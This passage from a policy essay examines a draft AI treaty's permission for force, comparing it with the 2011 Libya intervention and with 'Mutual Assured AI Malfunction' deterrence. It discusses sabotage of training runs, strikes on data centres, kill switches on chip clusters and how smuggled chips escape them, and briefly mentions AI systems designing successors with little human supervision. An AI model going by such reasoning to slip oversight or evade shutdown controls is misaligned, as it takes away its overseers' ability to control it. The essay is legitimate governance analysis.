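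Finke also recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed time, while a new organization works out when development can safely resume. The proposal concerns limits on computing, not force, but a fixed term would suit Article XII too. The treaty has no end date. If Article XII expired every few years, governments would have to examine how states had used it before renewing it.

### Sabotage without a treaty

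Other writers think that states will deter dangerous AI projects without any mandate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state would hold back from building superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would fear being dominated by whoever controlled the superintelligence, or being destroyed if nobody did. Their attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and eventually attacks on unrelated targets. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states may behave this way by default, but deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and disrupt it.

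MIRI objects that sabotage would probably delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A state that believed superintelligence would give it lasting dominance might accept such delays. Its rivals would then have to threaten things it valued more, including targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

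The American campaign against Ruritania also spread because attacks on the project itself had not worked. Under MAIM, no text would forbid regime change or require a public statement. No one could accuse the attacker of exceeding a mandate, so there would be no quarrel like the one over Resolution 1973, but that benefit would be small if the war spread.

Defenders of deterrence answer that the fear would be widely shared. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that even a country's allies would feel threatened if it let AI systems design their successors with hardly any human supervision. This makes it more plausible that states would act, but it doesn't explain when they would stop.

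MIRI's main recommendation was to draw the line earlier, at something outsiders can monitor, such as large concentrations of chips. Scher and colleagues did this seven months later with their limits on clusters and training. They also mention ways to stop a violator without bombing. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would permanently shut the clusters down, or require chips that need several countries' approval to keep running. These controls would be much safer than airstrikes if they worked, but older or smuggled chips in a country outside the agreement would not have them.

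### What Libya's disarmament taught other governments

In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Inspectors came in, and the Americans flew out uranium enrichment equipment. Sanctions ended and diplomatic relations resumed. A little over seven years after the announcement, the United States and Britain fired missiles at his forces.

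Within days of the first strikes, a spokesman for North Korea's Foreign Ministry said that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations and had then attacked it. He concluded that North Korea had been right to build up its military. This argument suited his government, which had already tested two nuclear devices and wanted to keep its weapons. The argument was still relevant in 2018, when North Korea threatened to pull out of a planned summit with President Trump after his national security adviser proposed a "Libya model" for its disarmament.

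Western governments bombed Libya because of an uprising that nobody had foreseen in 2003, not because it had disarmed. Libya was also years away from a usable nuclear weapon when it gave up its programme, and much of its equipment was still in boxes, so keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi. Still, NATO probably would not have attacked a Libya that already had the bomb. A government deciding whether to disarm has to consider that, however good NATO's reasons were in 2011.

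The draft treaty would require something similar. Each party would put its AI chips in places known to its rivals, and Scher and colleagues note that this would make the chips easier to disable if Article XII were needed. Governments may reasonably ask what would protect them afterwards from an attack over something unrelated to AI. The ban on regime change in paragraph 5 applies only to Protective Actions, so it would not cover such an attack.

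In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why such a promise would be hard to believe. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that AI might make the country so powerful that it could break its word with little consequence. The other, which they call the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change because new people take office or the same people change their minds.

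George W. Bush and Tony Blair had made the deal with Gaddafi, but Barack Obama and David Cameron were in office in 2011. Obama then changed his position on regime change within weeks. Even a promise that a government makes honestly can be unreliable, because leaders can be replaced or change their minds.

Patell and Guest see some hope, because a rival that is unsure whether the United States will ever gain such power, or would abuse it, may need only modest reassurance to decide against a preventive war. They suggest that the United States could make promises that are costly to break, or take steps that would make it difficult or impossible to threaten its rivals' survival. Under an AI treaty, the United States could accept Chinese inspectors and limits on its own chips before anyone asked a weaker country to do the same.

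China has particular reason to be cautious, because joining the treaty would mean endorsing a standing permission for force, and its officials have objected since 2011 to governments pursuing regime change under the guise of protection. But it would have the same veto on the Executive Council as the United States, whereas after abstaining on Libya it had no way to influence the campaign. Russia would be worse off than at the UN, because it would start with no vote.

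American and Chinese talks on AI have so far dealt with much easier subjects. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported. These steps resemble the first ones in the plan by Scher and colleagues, which are joint declarations and secure lines of communication. Limits on training and tests of verification come next, and the permission to use force would take effect only with the full treaty.
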